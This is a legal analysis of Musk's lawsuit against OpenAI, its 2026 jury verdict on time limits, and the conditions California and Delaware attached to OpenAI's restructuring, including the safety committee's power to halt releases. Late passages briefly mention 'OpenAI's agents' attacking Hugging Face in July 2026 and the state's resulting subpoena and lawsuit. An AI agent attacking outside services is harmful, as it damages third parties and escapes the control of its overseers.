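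At the time, OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking the conversion and any transfer of important assets until the case ended. A judge deciding such a request considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, which side would suffer more from a wrong decision, and what the public interest requires. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* of 4 March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called this relief "extraordinary and rarely granted".

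She refused it because she could not tell whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. The evidence was mostly emails among the founders, which she found "highly suggestive" because Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk about OpenAI's altruistic motives when he seemed upset. But there was also evidence that Musk had himself considered making OpenAI a for-profit company. She concluded that his chance of success was a "toss-up", which was not enough.

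Her other comments encouraged OpenAI's critics. She wrote that if a trust did exist, preventing a breach would be in the public interest, and briefly freezing OpenAI's structure would not be unfair because its founders had sworn not to use it to enrich themselves. According to Local News Matters, she agreed that a conversion paid for with the public's money causes serious and irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she offered to hold a trial on this claim alone that autumn, since the whole case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

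Several commentators, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, thought that Musk's main difficulty had been standing, and that an attorney general could bring the same claim and do better. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous post, correctly pointed out that Gonzalez Rogers had accepted in a footnote that Musk had standing. She doubted whether the founders' exchanges had created any trust. The commentators still had a point about attorneys general, because an attorney general could rely on the general dedication in OpenAI's certificate and would not need to prove that Musk had attached conditions to his gifts.

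### California refuses to join

Musk and his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, had meanwhile asked the California attorney general's office to make them relators. The office refused in a letter served on 14 April 2025. OpenAI notified the judge of the refusal the next day in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that Musk's request did not serve the overall public interest of Californians. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes her observation that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets "for his own use", whereas a relator generally has no personal stake. Her worry was reasonable because Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI, and two months earlier had led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the assets OpenAI's nonprofit controlled.

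Musk's lawyers told the court that the refusal was only preliminary and that he might challenge it (Harrison, 2025, *Musk may challenge California on any decision not to join suit*). Noble replied that the law gave Musk no right to reconsideration, and in June the office declined to reverse its decision (MLex, 2025, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*).

When it refused, the office was conducting its own investigation, which ended in the October 2025 conditions, and it had not cleared OpenAI of wrongdoing. The refusal illustrates a problem with the relator system. Suing a company as rich as OpenAI is expensive, and the people most willing to pay are likely to be competitors or former partners with something to gain. A person with no stake is a more suitable relator but will seldom have the money. Delaware's attorney general took a middle course and filed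 a brief in Musk's case without joining either side.

### Why the judge let a donor proceed

OpenAI had completed its restructuring by January 2026, and it asked Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment. A judge grants this, without a trial, when the important facts are undisputed and the law clearly favors one side. OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing as a donor, that he had lost any interest in the money by giving it through intermediaries, and that he had attached no specific purpose to it. She rejected all three arguments on 15 January.

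On the first point, OpenAI argued that California had adopted the second Restatement, which excludes settlors from suing, and had never adopted the third. Gonzalez Rogers answered that California's courts follow the common law of trusts as it develops, and that several already consult the third Restatement. She also found that Musk had a special interest in how OpenAI used his gifts. Her reading of the recent cases is sensible, but California's Supreme Court has not ruled on the point, and another judge could give more weight to the second Restatement, which that court endorsed in *Holt*.

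OpenAI's second argument was that Musk could not have suffered an injury over money that was no longer his. Until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, he paid through YC.org, a charity that could accept money on its behalf. After that he gave, as wealthy Americans often do, through donor-advised funds run by Fidelity and Vanguard. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The fund's sponsor owns the money from the start and doesn't have to follow the recommendations.

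Its main authority was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a federal appeals court rejected a suit by a donor who complained that his fund charged excessive fees. Gonzalez Rogers noted that Pinkert had no right to advise on the money that paid the fees. Musk did have a right to advise where his donations went, and he had used it. He was also suing the charity that received the money for breaking its terms, not the fund that passed it on. Nobody had found an instance in which the funds or YC.org failed to send OpenAI what he recommended. She wrote that ruling otherwise would make a large share of charitable trusts harder to enforce.

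That consequence is real, because large donors regularly use these funds. Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning is less convincing on how Musk's conditions came to apply to OpenAI. Fidelity was giving away its own money when it made a grant, so Musk would still have to show that OpenAI had accepted the grant on his terms. She could leave that question for trial because OpenAI's founders had dealt with him directly.

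Third, OpenAI argued that Musk had made general gifts, which create no separate trust. Musk testified that he had attached two terms, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that these terms merely repeated what it was already doing. Gonzalez Rogers did not think this mattered, because under the third Restatement, money given to a research hospital to support medical research creates a trust even though the hospital already does research. Whether Musk had attached the terms was a disputed fact.

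Neither of the conditions Musk alleged, openness and nonprofit status, was about safety, although the founders had agreed that safety should be a "first-class requirement". If he had proved both, a court could have enforced them, but it would not have had a rule about when to test a model or delay its release. Publishing a very capable model openly might even make it more dangerous. A donor who wanted to bind an AI developer to particular safety measures would need to name them when making the gift.

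In a footnote, Gonzalez Rogers also touched on which state's law governs OpenAI. The company argued that California's statute on who may sue did not apply because OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit and came under the internal affairs doctrine. She disagreed, since OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, did most of its business there and had allegedly broken its duties there. This helps California's attorney general, but Gonzalez Rogers was deciding who could sue and did not consider whether California could hold the directors to a stricter standard of conduct than Delaware's.

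### The trial and the verdict

In April 2026, shortly before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims. MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) reports that he promised not to seek any award for himself, xAI or any fund he controlled, in response to the judge's concern that he might use the case to enrich himself. He asked instead that any money go to OpenAI's charity. The two remaining claims against OpenAI were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness should be given back. Musk also claimed that Microsoft had helped with the breach.

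Musk sought up to $134 billion in what he called "ill-gotten gains". Fortune (2026) reported that he also asked for an order returning OpenAI to nonprofit status and removing Altman and Brockman. OpenAI complained that he had made these demands at the last minute. They would have been hard to carry out, because by then outside investors and employees held most of the PBC's shares, and many of them had done nothing wrong.

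Gonzalez Rogers divided the trial into two phases, the first on whether the defendants were liable and the second on remedies. A jury of nine would hear the first phase, but only to advise her, because breach of trust is historically a claim for a judge to decide and carries no automatic right to a jury. When Musk's lawyers asked what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could testify about, she told them that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial.

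Testimony began on 28 April and took up most of three weeks. Some of the most striking evidence came from Brockman's private journal. In November 2017, when he and Altman were assuring Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to that: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (A "b-corp" here is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He thought it would be "morally bankrupt" to convert the company without Musk. OpenAI's witnesses replied that Musk had demanded control for himself, tried to merge the venture into Tesla, and stopped funding it when the others refused. The journal raises real doubts about what the founders told Musk, but the witnesses' account, if true, weakens his claim to have been defending a principle.

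None of it affected the result, because the jury unanimously found on 18 May that all the claims were filed too late. The jurors deliberated for less than two hours and never got beyond the first question on their verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers had started hearing evidence on remedies while they were out, and an expert was explaining how to trace $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations when the clerk interrupted with news of the verdict.

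The judge adopted the finding as her own and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026).

William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, called the verdict substantive, while Musk called it "a calendar technicality". Savitt was right to the extent that the jury had rejected Musk's explanation of why he waited to sue. But neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached one, so the verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI's restructuring was proper or whether anyone stole a charity. The judge last assessed whether the donations had created a trust in March 2025, when she called the question a "toss-up" on a preliminary record.

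Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeal courts rarely disturb findings of fact, and when someone should have discovered a wrong is largely a question of fact. Musk would have a better chance if he could show that the judge misstated the law on time limits. OpenAI could use an appeal to challenge her ruling on donors' standing, which does not bind other courts. Musk's competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were not part of this trial, and Swift (2026) reported that both sides were turning to a possible second trial.

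### Time limits and gradual change

A limitation period is a deadline for bringing a lawsuit. These deadlines exist because memories fade and documents disappear, and because people need to rely on arrangements that nobody has challenged. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The period normally starts when the last element of the claim is in place. Under the discovery rule, it starts when the plaintiff first has reason to know about the wrong, if that is later.

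Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so his trust claim depended on what had happened, and what he could have known, by 5 August 2021. The evidence in the January order gives this sequence.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What Musk knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Drafted terms for a for-profit partnership | Received the draft from Altman and did not reply |
| March 2019 | Announced the partnership, with capped returns, and later moved nearly all its intellectual property and all its staff there | Received a draft announcement; asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest |
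| July 2019 | Took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft | Microsoft announced the deal publicly |
| September 2020 | Had licensed its GPT-3 model exclusively to Microsoft | Wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| 5 August 2021 | | Three-year cut-off for the trust claim |
| January 2023 | Took a further $10 billion from Microsoft | Says that he discovered the wrong this year |

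Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until the 2023 investment effectively removed the cap on profits. Under that deal, Microsoft could receive up to $60 billion at first, and the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, reaching about $370 billion after ten increases. There was also no evidence that Altman had told him in 2019 how high the original caps were, or that nearly all of the nonprofit's assets were leaving it. These points persuaded Gonzalez Rogers to leave the question to a jury. But Musk wrote in 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, which makes it hard for him to claim that he had no reason to investigate before August 2021.

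A gradual change makes it hard for any private plaintiff to choose when to sue, which helps a charity's directors even if they didn't plan it. In 2019 OpenAI could describe its new company as a way to pay for the mission, with limited returns and the nonprofit in control. A donor who sued then would have had to persuade a judge that this modest-looking step was already a breach, and would probably have lost. By 2023 the change was much easier to see, but OpenAI could argue that the donor should have objected to the first step.

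Secrecy can extend the time for suing, but it also makes a case harder to discover. Musk obtained Brockman's journal only through the lawsuit. By contrast, when OpenAI announced a new structure on its website, it gave every donor a reason to ask questions, so the time limit could begin to run for all of them.

California relaxes the rule for some repeated wrongs. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), a business said it was repeatedly overcharged on its copier lease. The state's Supreme Court held that each wrongful charge could start its own limitation period. A donor might similarly argue that OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring was a new breach with a new deadline. That argument would be strongest for what OpenAI gave up in 2025, such as the caps on investors' profits. It would do little to recover the assets that left the nonprofit in 2019.

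California's attorney general has longer to sue, because the state's Government Code allows ten years to bring a case against a charity or its directors over a charitable trust. For the 2019 transfer, that period would run until about 2029, even though OpenAI reported the new company to the attorney general's office when the company was created. Had California made Musk a relator, he could have argued that the ten-year limit applied to him too, so the state's refusal may have lost him a longer deadline as well as an ally. Delaware's deadline is harder to predict. Its Court of Chancery often considers whether a plaintiff delayed unreasonably and whether the delay harmed the other side, but American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold a state to the deadlines that apply to private parties.

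Ten years is still a limit, and an attorney general who has watched a charity change without objecting will have trouble explaining why only the last small step was unlawful. More specific duties would make enforcement easier. If OpenAI had to give an attorney general a safety report every quarter, each missing report would be a separate breach on a known date, and it would not matter much when the company first began to depart from its charitable purpose.

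## The conditions California and Delaware attached to OpenAI's restructuring

In late October 2025, OpenAI accepted about twenty conditions, and in return the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not oppose its restructuring. Unlike OpenAI's earlier pledges, these were promises to officials who could sue. California recorded the conditions in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October (the California MOU), and Delaware listed similar ones in a Statement of No Objection (the Delaware Statement).

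### Where the leverage came from

The attorneys general reviewed the restructuring under their power over charitable property. California requires a charity incorporated there to notify the attorney general at least 20 days before it disposes of substantially all its assets outside its ordinary activities. The attorney general can investigate in that time and ask a court to stop the transfer. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation and might have argued that the rule did not cover it, but it gave California notice of its final plan on 10 and 13 October.

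Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review of OpenAI's restructuring on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), state law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Khari Johnson of CalMatters reported that California had sent OpenAI a letter asking about its asset transfers, its restructuring plan and the value of its assets, with answers due by 8 January 2025.

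OpenAI had good reason to avoid a lawsuit. According to Obsolete, the company might have had to repay investors $26.6 billion if it did not restructure, and even a suit that the state lost could have delayed the deal for months. OpenAI also had some leverage, because its executives had reportedly discussed leaving California. Sam Altman later wrote that he had told Attorney General Rob Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if sued. Still, the first condition in the California MOU is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and much of the preamble is about jobs and tax revenue.

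The attorneys general had the most leverage before the restructuring closed. Now they have to show that OpenAI has broken a particular duty, so the exact wording of the conditions matters a great deal.

### Control through Class N stock

The table lists the main terms, with paragraph numbers from both documents. The Delaware numbers come from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Page Hedley, Tyler Whitmer and two other organizers of the campaign against OpenAI's original plan.

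| What OpenAI agreed | California MOU | Delaware Statement |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them | 2 | 1 |
| The PBC has the same mission as the Foundation | 3 | 2 |
| The PBC follows the principles in the OpenAI Charter | 4 | 3 |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | 8 | 6 |
| The Safety and Security Committee reviews safety and can halt releases | 9, 11 | 7, 9 |
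| The committee's chair stays off the PBC's board | 10 | 8 |
| The PBC gives the Foundation staff, research and technology | 13 | 11 |
| A second director serves only the Foundation within a year | 14 | 12 |
| Independent directors form a majority of the PBC's board | 15 | 13 |
| The PBC reports publicly every year | 17 | 15 |
| OpenAI meets regularly with the attorney general | 18 | 16 |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of major changes | 19 | 17 |

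The Foundation controls the PBC through Class N stock, which carries the right to choose directors. In an ordinary company, shareholders hold that right in proportion to their shares. Class N stock is separate from the Foundation's 26% stake. As Aguilar and Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the Foundation could therefore sell the whole stake and still control the board.

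Paragraph 2 of the California MOU gives the Foundation's board the "sole power" to appoint the PBC's directors. The board can also remove them, but the MOU doesn't call that power "sole". Not For Private Gain found the reason in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation's own votes make two-thirds hard to reach. Still, a director who put safety ahead of profit would have to worry about being removed by investors as well as by the Foundation.

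Under Paragraph 7, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to sell its material assets, change its stated public benefit, create other shares that vote on directors, or amend its certificate in ways that would particularly harm the holder of Class N stock. Without this requirement, the PBC could leave the Class N shares in place but make them worthless.

But paragraphs 2 and 7 apply only as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, and the decision to give it up is "in the control of the NFP Board" (the Foundation's board). The directors would still owe charitable duties in making that decision. If they gave up control for nothing, an attorney general would have a good case against them. If they sold it for many billions of dollars, the situation would be closer to the Queen of Angels Hospital case, where a fair rent did not excuse a charity for abandoning its work. But a Delaware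 judge might well defer to the board.

### The mission-only rule

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) normally have to balance several interests, but Paragraph 8 requires the directors of OpenAI's PBC to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". OpenAI wrote this rule into the PBC's certificate, and it also covers the Safety and Security Committee's decisions.

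The California MOU describes this provision as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law. That section puts a company's board in charge of its affairs, except where the statute or the company's certificate provides otherwise. OpenAI used the exception to limit what its directors could take into account. An investor might object that a different section requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance competing interests, and that a certificate cannot override that requirement. OpenAI could answer that giving the mission full weight on one kind of decision is a way of balancing, and that investors could read the clause before they bought shares. OpenAI's answer seems better, but it would be safer to have a court ruling.

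The rule makes some breaches much easier to prove. Suppose the directors approve a risky release, and their emails show they did it to support the share price. An attorney general would not need to convince a judge that the model was too dangerous, because the directors' reason would itself break the rule. Under the usual balancing duty, the same emails might help the directors by showing that they considered shareholders.

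Violations of the rule are harder to detect when directors give better reasons for their decisions. The mission is broader than safety, so a director could still count the expected benefits of an early release as a reason for it. The rule also doesn't tell directors how much risk to accept.

It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Aguilar and Bracy noted that the PBC's founding document leaves "safety and security decisions" undefined. The California MOU helps by including everything the committee decides, but a matter that never reaches the committee may fall outside the rule. The rule surely covers releasing a model that can write cyberattacks, but it is harder to say whether it covers a cut in the computing power for alignment research or a contract that commits the company to a launch date. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule does not expressly extend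 to lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

Changing the mission-only rule would require the Foundation's approval, because paragraph 7 protects the part of the certificate that contains it. The attorney general's right to advance notice under paragraph 19 is narrower, covering only a change to "the PBC mission" or a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. The Foundation could argue that deleting the rule did neither. Bonta would reply that the deletion plainly defeated paragraph 8, but he might not get to make that argument until after it had taken effect.

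### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, had four members when the restructuring closed. Under paragraph 11, it can require the PBC to take measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even when a model has passed the tests in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and could otherwise be released.

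Paragraph 9 requires the Foundation and the PBC to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must promptly give the attorney general a copy of the contract and of any material amendment. The contract is stronger than a board policy because the PBC owes the duty to the Foundation, a separate legal entity, and can't cancel it alone. However, the Foundation might agree to amend the contract.

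Outsiders can't tell exactly how far the approval right extends. Paragraph 9 refers to powers that the nonprofit's board granted in a written resolution of 15 September 2024 and to the committee's practice before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain reported in November 2025 that the resolution was not public. The quoted part covers safety practices in both "model development and deployment", so the committee has a good claim to supervise dangerous experiments inside the company. But if the committee reviewed only finished models before the restructuring, the PBC might argue that the approval right covers only those.

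The chair must be a member of the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the role. Paragraph 10 entitles him to attend meetings of the PBC's board and its committees. He also receives the information the PBC's directors regularly receive, and any other safety information they are given. He has no express right to information that executives withhold from the directors.

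Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role," according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. He added that much would depend on the committee's members and their ties to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at the company, thought the committee needed more independence.

### Resources, independence and reporting

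Under paragraph 13 of the California MOU, the Foundation can obtain the staff and technical access it needs for oversight. The PBC must provide reasonable help free of charge, including access to its research, models and employees, and can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's consent. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. This is one of the best-drafted terms in the MOU because it establishes in advance who settles a dispute.

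But the Foundation has to ask. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition's *OpenAI Report Card* treated the California MOU as requiring the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but no paragraph of the MOU requires this. Four part-time directors could rely entirely on the PBC's own safety reports without breaking any express term. Not For Private Gain urged the directors to hire full-time staff and outside experts.

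The paragraphs on independence allow most of the overlap between the two boards to continue. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, and paragraph 14 required only that a second Foundation director be off the PBC's board within a year. Paragraph 15 requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning that they aren't employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete cited research by two watchdog groups, which found that three of the directors OpenAI called independent had potential conflicts because they ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or could benefit from its growth.

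Directors who serve on the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC must take annual training on their separate duties. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, so an employee of the company the Foundation controls helps train the Foundation's directors.

OpenAI also has to keep the public and the attorney general informed. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law doesn't otherwise require. Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior PBC managers every quarter or more often if needed. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations", but no paragraph specifically requires it to disclose test results, serious incidents or the safety committee's decisions. A breach would be easy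 to prove if OpenAI published no annual report, but harder to prove if it published one that covered only the benefits of its products.

Paragraph 19 is much more precise and requires the Foundation to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. Under paragraph 20, the notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can also hire experts to review the transaction and charge reasonable costs to the Foundation.

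The attorney general can't veto the transaction, so if talks fail, the office has to persuade a judge to block it. Twenty-one days is a short time to prepare a case about a company of OpenAI's size, although an incomplete notice may give the office longer. The list also omits the Foundation surrendering its Class N stock. A surrender would almost certainly be a change of control, but the drafters could easily have listed it.

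### The promise to stop competing and assist

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with a value-aligned rival that was close to building AGI, and to help it instead, because it feared a late race without time for safety precautions. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says the promise might apply, for example, if the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

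Paragraph 4 of the California MOU requires the PBC to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain quoted a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office, who had told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". The group agreed that the Charter was important, since it had feared that the new company would drop the promise altogether. But it pointed out that the PBC's certificate does not include the promise, and thought the certificate had to include it to bind the company legally.

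An attorney general would have trouble using paragraph 4 to enforce the Charter's promise to stop competing with a value-aligned rival that is close to AGI. The phrase "principles the PBC will use" is weaker than an undertaking to do everything in the Charter. OpenAI would also have a large say in whether a rival met those conditions, and it is hard to imagine OpenAI deciding that its main competitor did without a great deal of pressure. The California MOU identifies the Charter by its web address and attaches no copy, so if OpenAI edits the page, the parties could even dispute which version applies. Paragraph 4 is more useful as evidence. If the Foundation's directors claimed that the mission required OpenAI to win the race, an attorney general could point out that OpenAI had just reaffirmed a document in which it promised to give up the race in some circumstances.

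### How the Delaware Statement differs

The two documents have much the same content. Their mission-only paragraphs are almost identical in wording, and both attorneys general obtained the halt power, the independent chair and advance notice of major changes. Only California added terms about keeping the headquarters in the state.

The California and Delaware documents differ more in legal form. The California MOU is an agreement between two named parties. Delaware's statement of no objection is a declaration by the attorney general that she will not oppose the transaction, given the company's commitments. The Delaware governor's office called the outcome a settlement in the title of its press release, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025). That word may mislead readers, because a settlement often ends a lawsuit and a court can enter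 it as an order. No court had entered either document as an order, so a breach would not be contempt of court.

If OpenAI broke a commitment in the Delaware Statement, Jennings could argue that the company had made a binding promise in exchange for her not suing. She could also argue that she had relied on the commitment, or bring an ordinary claim that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties. Obsolete reported that both attorneys general had made their decisions contingent on the conditions and had reserved the right to go to court. Jennings also has the advantage that Delaware law governs the directors' duties and the state's Court of Chancery regularly hears such cases.

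California accepted Delaware law for at least some purposes. Paragraph 5 describes the duties of the Foundation's directors "in accordance with Delaware law", which will make it harder for California to argue for a stricter standard of its own. But in paragraph 6, OpenAI acknowledged that the Foundation holds charitable assets in California that benefit Californians. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers had referred only to a "purported" charitable trust.

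### How binding the California MOU is

The California MOU avoids the main defects of a public pledge. It has named parties, and OpenAI accepted conditions in exchange for Bonta's agreement not to object to the restructuring. Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so OpenAI can't argue that the court has no power over it. Paragraph 27 allows termination only if both parties agree in writing. The agreement has no expiry date, and a later attorney general inherits it.

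Bonta also kept his other powers. In paragraph 28 he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", and under paragraph 23 the agreement does not decide either party's rights in other litigation. His promise not to object depended, under paragraph 22, on OpenAI having left out no material facts. If OpenAI turned out to have hidden something important, Bonta could argue that he was free to object, although a court would hesitate to unwind a company whose shares had since passed to thousands of people.

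The agreement is weaker on who has to perform it. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) names only the attorney general and the nonprofit, now the Foundation, as parties. Many of the terms describe what the PBC will do, but a contract does not normally bind a company that never agreed to it. The PBC may not have signed because OpenAI filed the PBC's certificate on 28 October, a day after the date on the agreement, but the attorney general could have required it to join afterwards. Without the PBC as a party, he would have to sue the Foundation for failing to make the PBC comply. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed for the Foundation, which suggests that little separated the charity from the business.

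Whether these terms are promises is also open to argument, because the document lists them under the heading "Representations". In contract law, a representation is usually a statement of fact that the other side relies on, while a promise is a commitment to do something. Paragraph 8, for example, describes what the PBC's certificate "contains". That was true when the restructuring closed, and OpenAI might argue that a later amendment would not make it false. The attorney general would have the stronger argument for most terms, because the list begins "It is therefore agreed", much of it describes what OpenAI "will" do, and he relied on the terms as lasting protections. Still, writing every term as a promise would have avoided the question.

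Some of the promises are too vague to enforce. In September 2025, the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. OpenAI later agreed, in paragraph 12, to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", a promise that almost any measure would satisfy.

Finally, the agreement sets no penalty for a breach and appoints no monitor. The experts provided for in paragraph 20 help only with transactions that require notice, so the attorney general must supervise everything else on the office's own budget. California has been adding staff expertise for this work. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Bonta was building an AI oversight program and had told OpenAI of the state's "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products.

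### If the PBC ignores a halt order

Suppose the safety committee orders the PBC on a Monday to hold back a new model, and the PBC releases it on Wednesday.

Kolter might hear about the plan beforehand if the PBC's board discussed it, since he can attend the meetings. If executives acted alone, he would learn of the release when everyone else did. The attorney general would see the release too, but might not know that the committee had forbidden it, because OpenAI does not have to report halt orders to the state. Unless Kolter or an employee called the attorney general's office, the matter might not come up until the next quarterly meeting, possibly almost three months later.

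The Foundation could act fastest. It could sue to enforce the contract required by paragraph 9, and judges can hear an emergency request within a day or two. It could also replace the PBC's directors under paragraph 2, perhaps on the same day, and the new directors could withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Our structure* confirms that the Foundation can replace directors "at any time".

Enforcement would be difficult because nearly the same people sit on both boards. If the PBC's directors had approved the release in defiance of the committee, most of the Foundation's directors would have to sue the company over a decision they had just helped make, or remove themselves from its board. Some might do so after taking legal advice about their duties to the charity, but others might prefer to persuade the committee to withdraw its order.

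If the Foundation did nothing, Bonta could sue it in San Francisco under paragraph 24. He could argue that the committee's approval right under paragraph 9 was not "effective" and that the directors had neglected the duties described in paragraphs 5 and 6. Once his office knew about the order, it could probably ask for emergency relief within days. The court could order the Foundation to enforce its contract or use its Class N powers. Jennings could bring a similar case in Delaware. Large shareholders might also have a claim against the PBC's directors, but they would have less reason to want the model withdrawn.

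Bonta would probably add a claim under another law to get an order against the PBC itself. His office did this in November 2026, when it sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to a business whether or not it has signed any agreement.

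Bonta would have a strong case here because the committee gave a clear order and the PBC disobeyed it. If the model runs only on OpenAI's own servers, a court order could still help a week later because OpenAI can switch the model off. But no court could get back the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, if the PBC had published them.

### If the committee never orders a halt

A committee that never uses its power seems more likely, and is harder to deal with. It might, for example, approve every model for three years, including one its own staff thought was unsafe.

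None of this violates paragraph 11, which allows the committee to halt a release but does not specify when it must. An attorney general would have to rely on the directors' general duties in paragraphs 5 and 6, or on the mission-only rule. A claim based on the general duties would face the same problem as one under charity law, where courts defer to directors who considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons. The mission-only rule gives the attorney general a better chance if the records show that financial considerations influenced the committee.

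The attorney general would first need those records. The California MOU does not require the committee to keep minutes of its reasoning or send them to the state, and the state's express right to request further information covers only the transactions in paragraph 19. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to insist on written records made at the time of each important decision. An attorney general could raise the subject at a quarterly meeting, but a manager could truthfully answer that the committee had reviewed every model and say nothing more.

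The office can also use its separate power to issue subpoenas, but this is slower. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In its November complaint, the state alleged that OpenAI had so far supplied mainly public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are only the state's allegations, but if it takes four months and a lawsuit to get documents about a widely reported attack, an attorney general is unlikely to learn in time about a committee meeting that receives no publicity.

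The committee's members might also have reasons to say yes. All except Kolter sat on the PBC's board when the restructuring closed. Not For Private Gain also raised concerns about the Foundation's warrant, which brings it extra shares only if the PBC grows fast enough. A delay that protected the public could cost the charity a great deal of money. The mission-only rule forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's, but directors could tell themselves that more money for the Foundation serves the mission by funding more good works.

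In this case nobody can act quickly. An attorney general might spend months investigating and then years in court, and by then the PBC would have replaced the model with several newer ones. A lawsuit would come too late to stop the release that prompted it, though it could still lead to changes in the committee, such as new members or proper staff.

### Whether the deal was a good one

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen had asked the attorneys general to reject the plan. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". The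 coalition wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to a wholly independent nonprofit. It cited the health insurer Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets into a for-profit company in the 1990s.

Weissman's complaint about the past is slightly overstated, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, but his quick return supports the larger point. The California MOU gives the Foundation's directors better legal tools against a separate company than their predecessors had, but it can't make the directors willing to use those tools.

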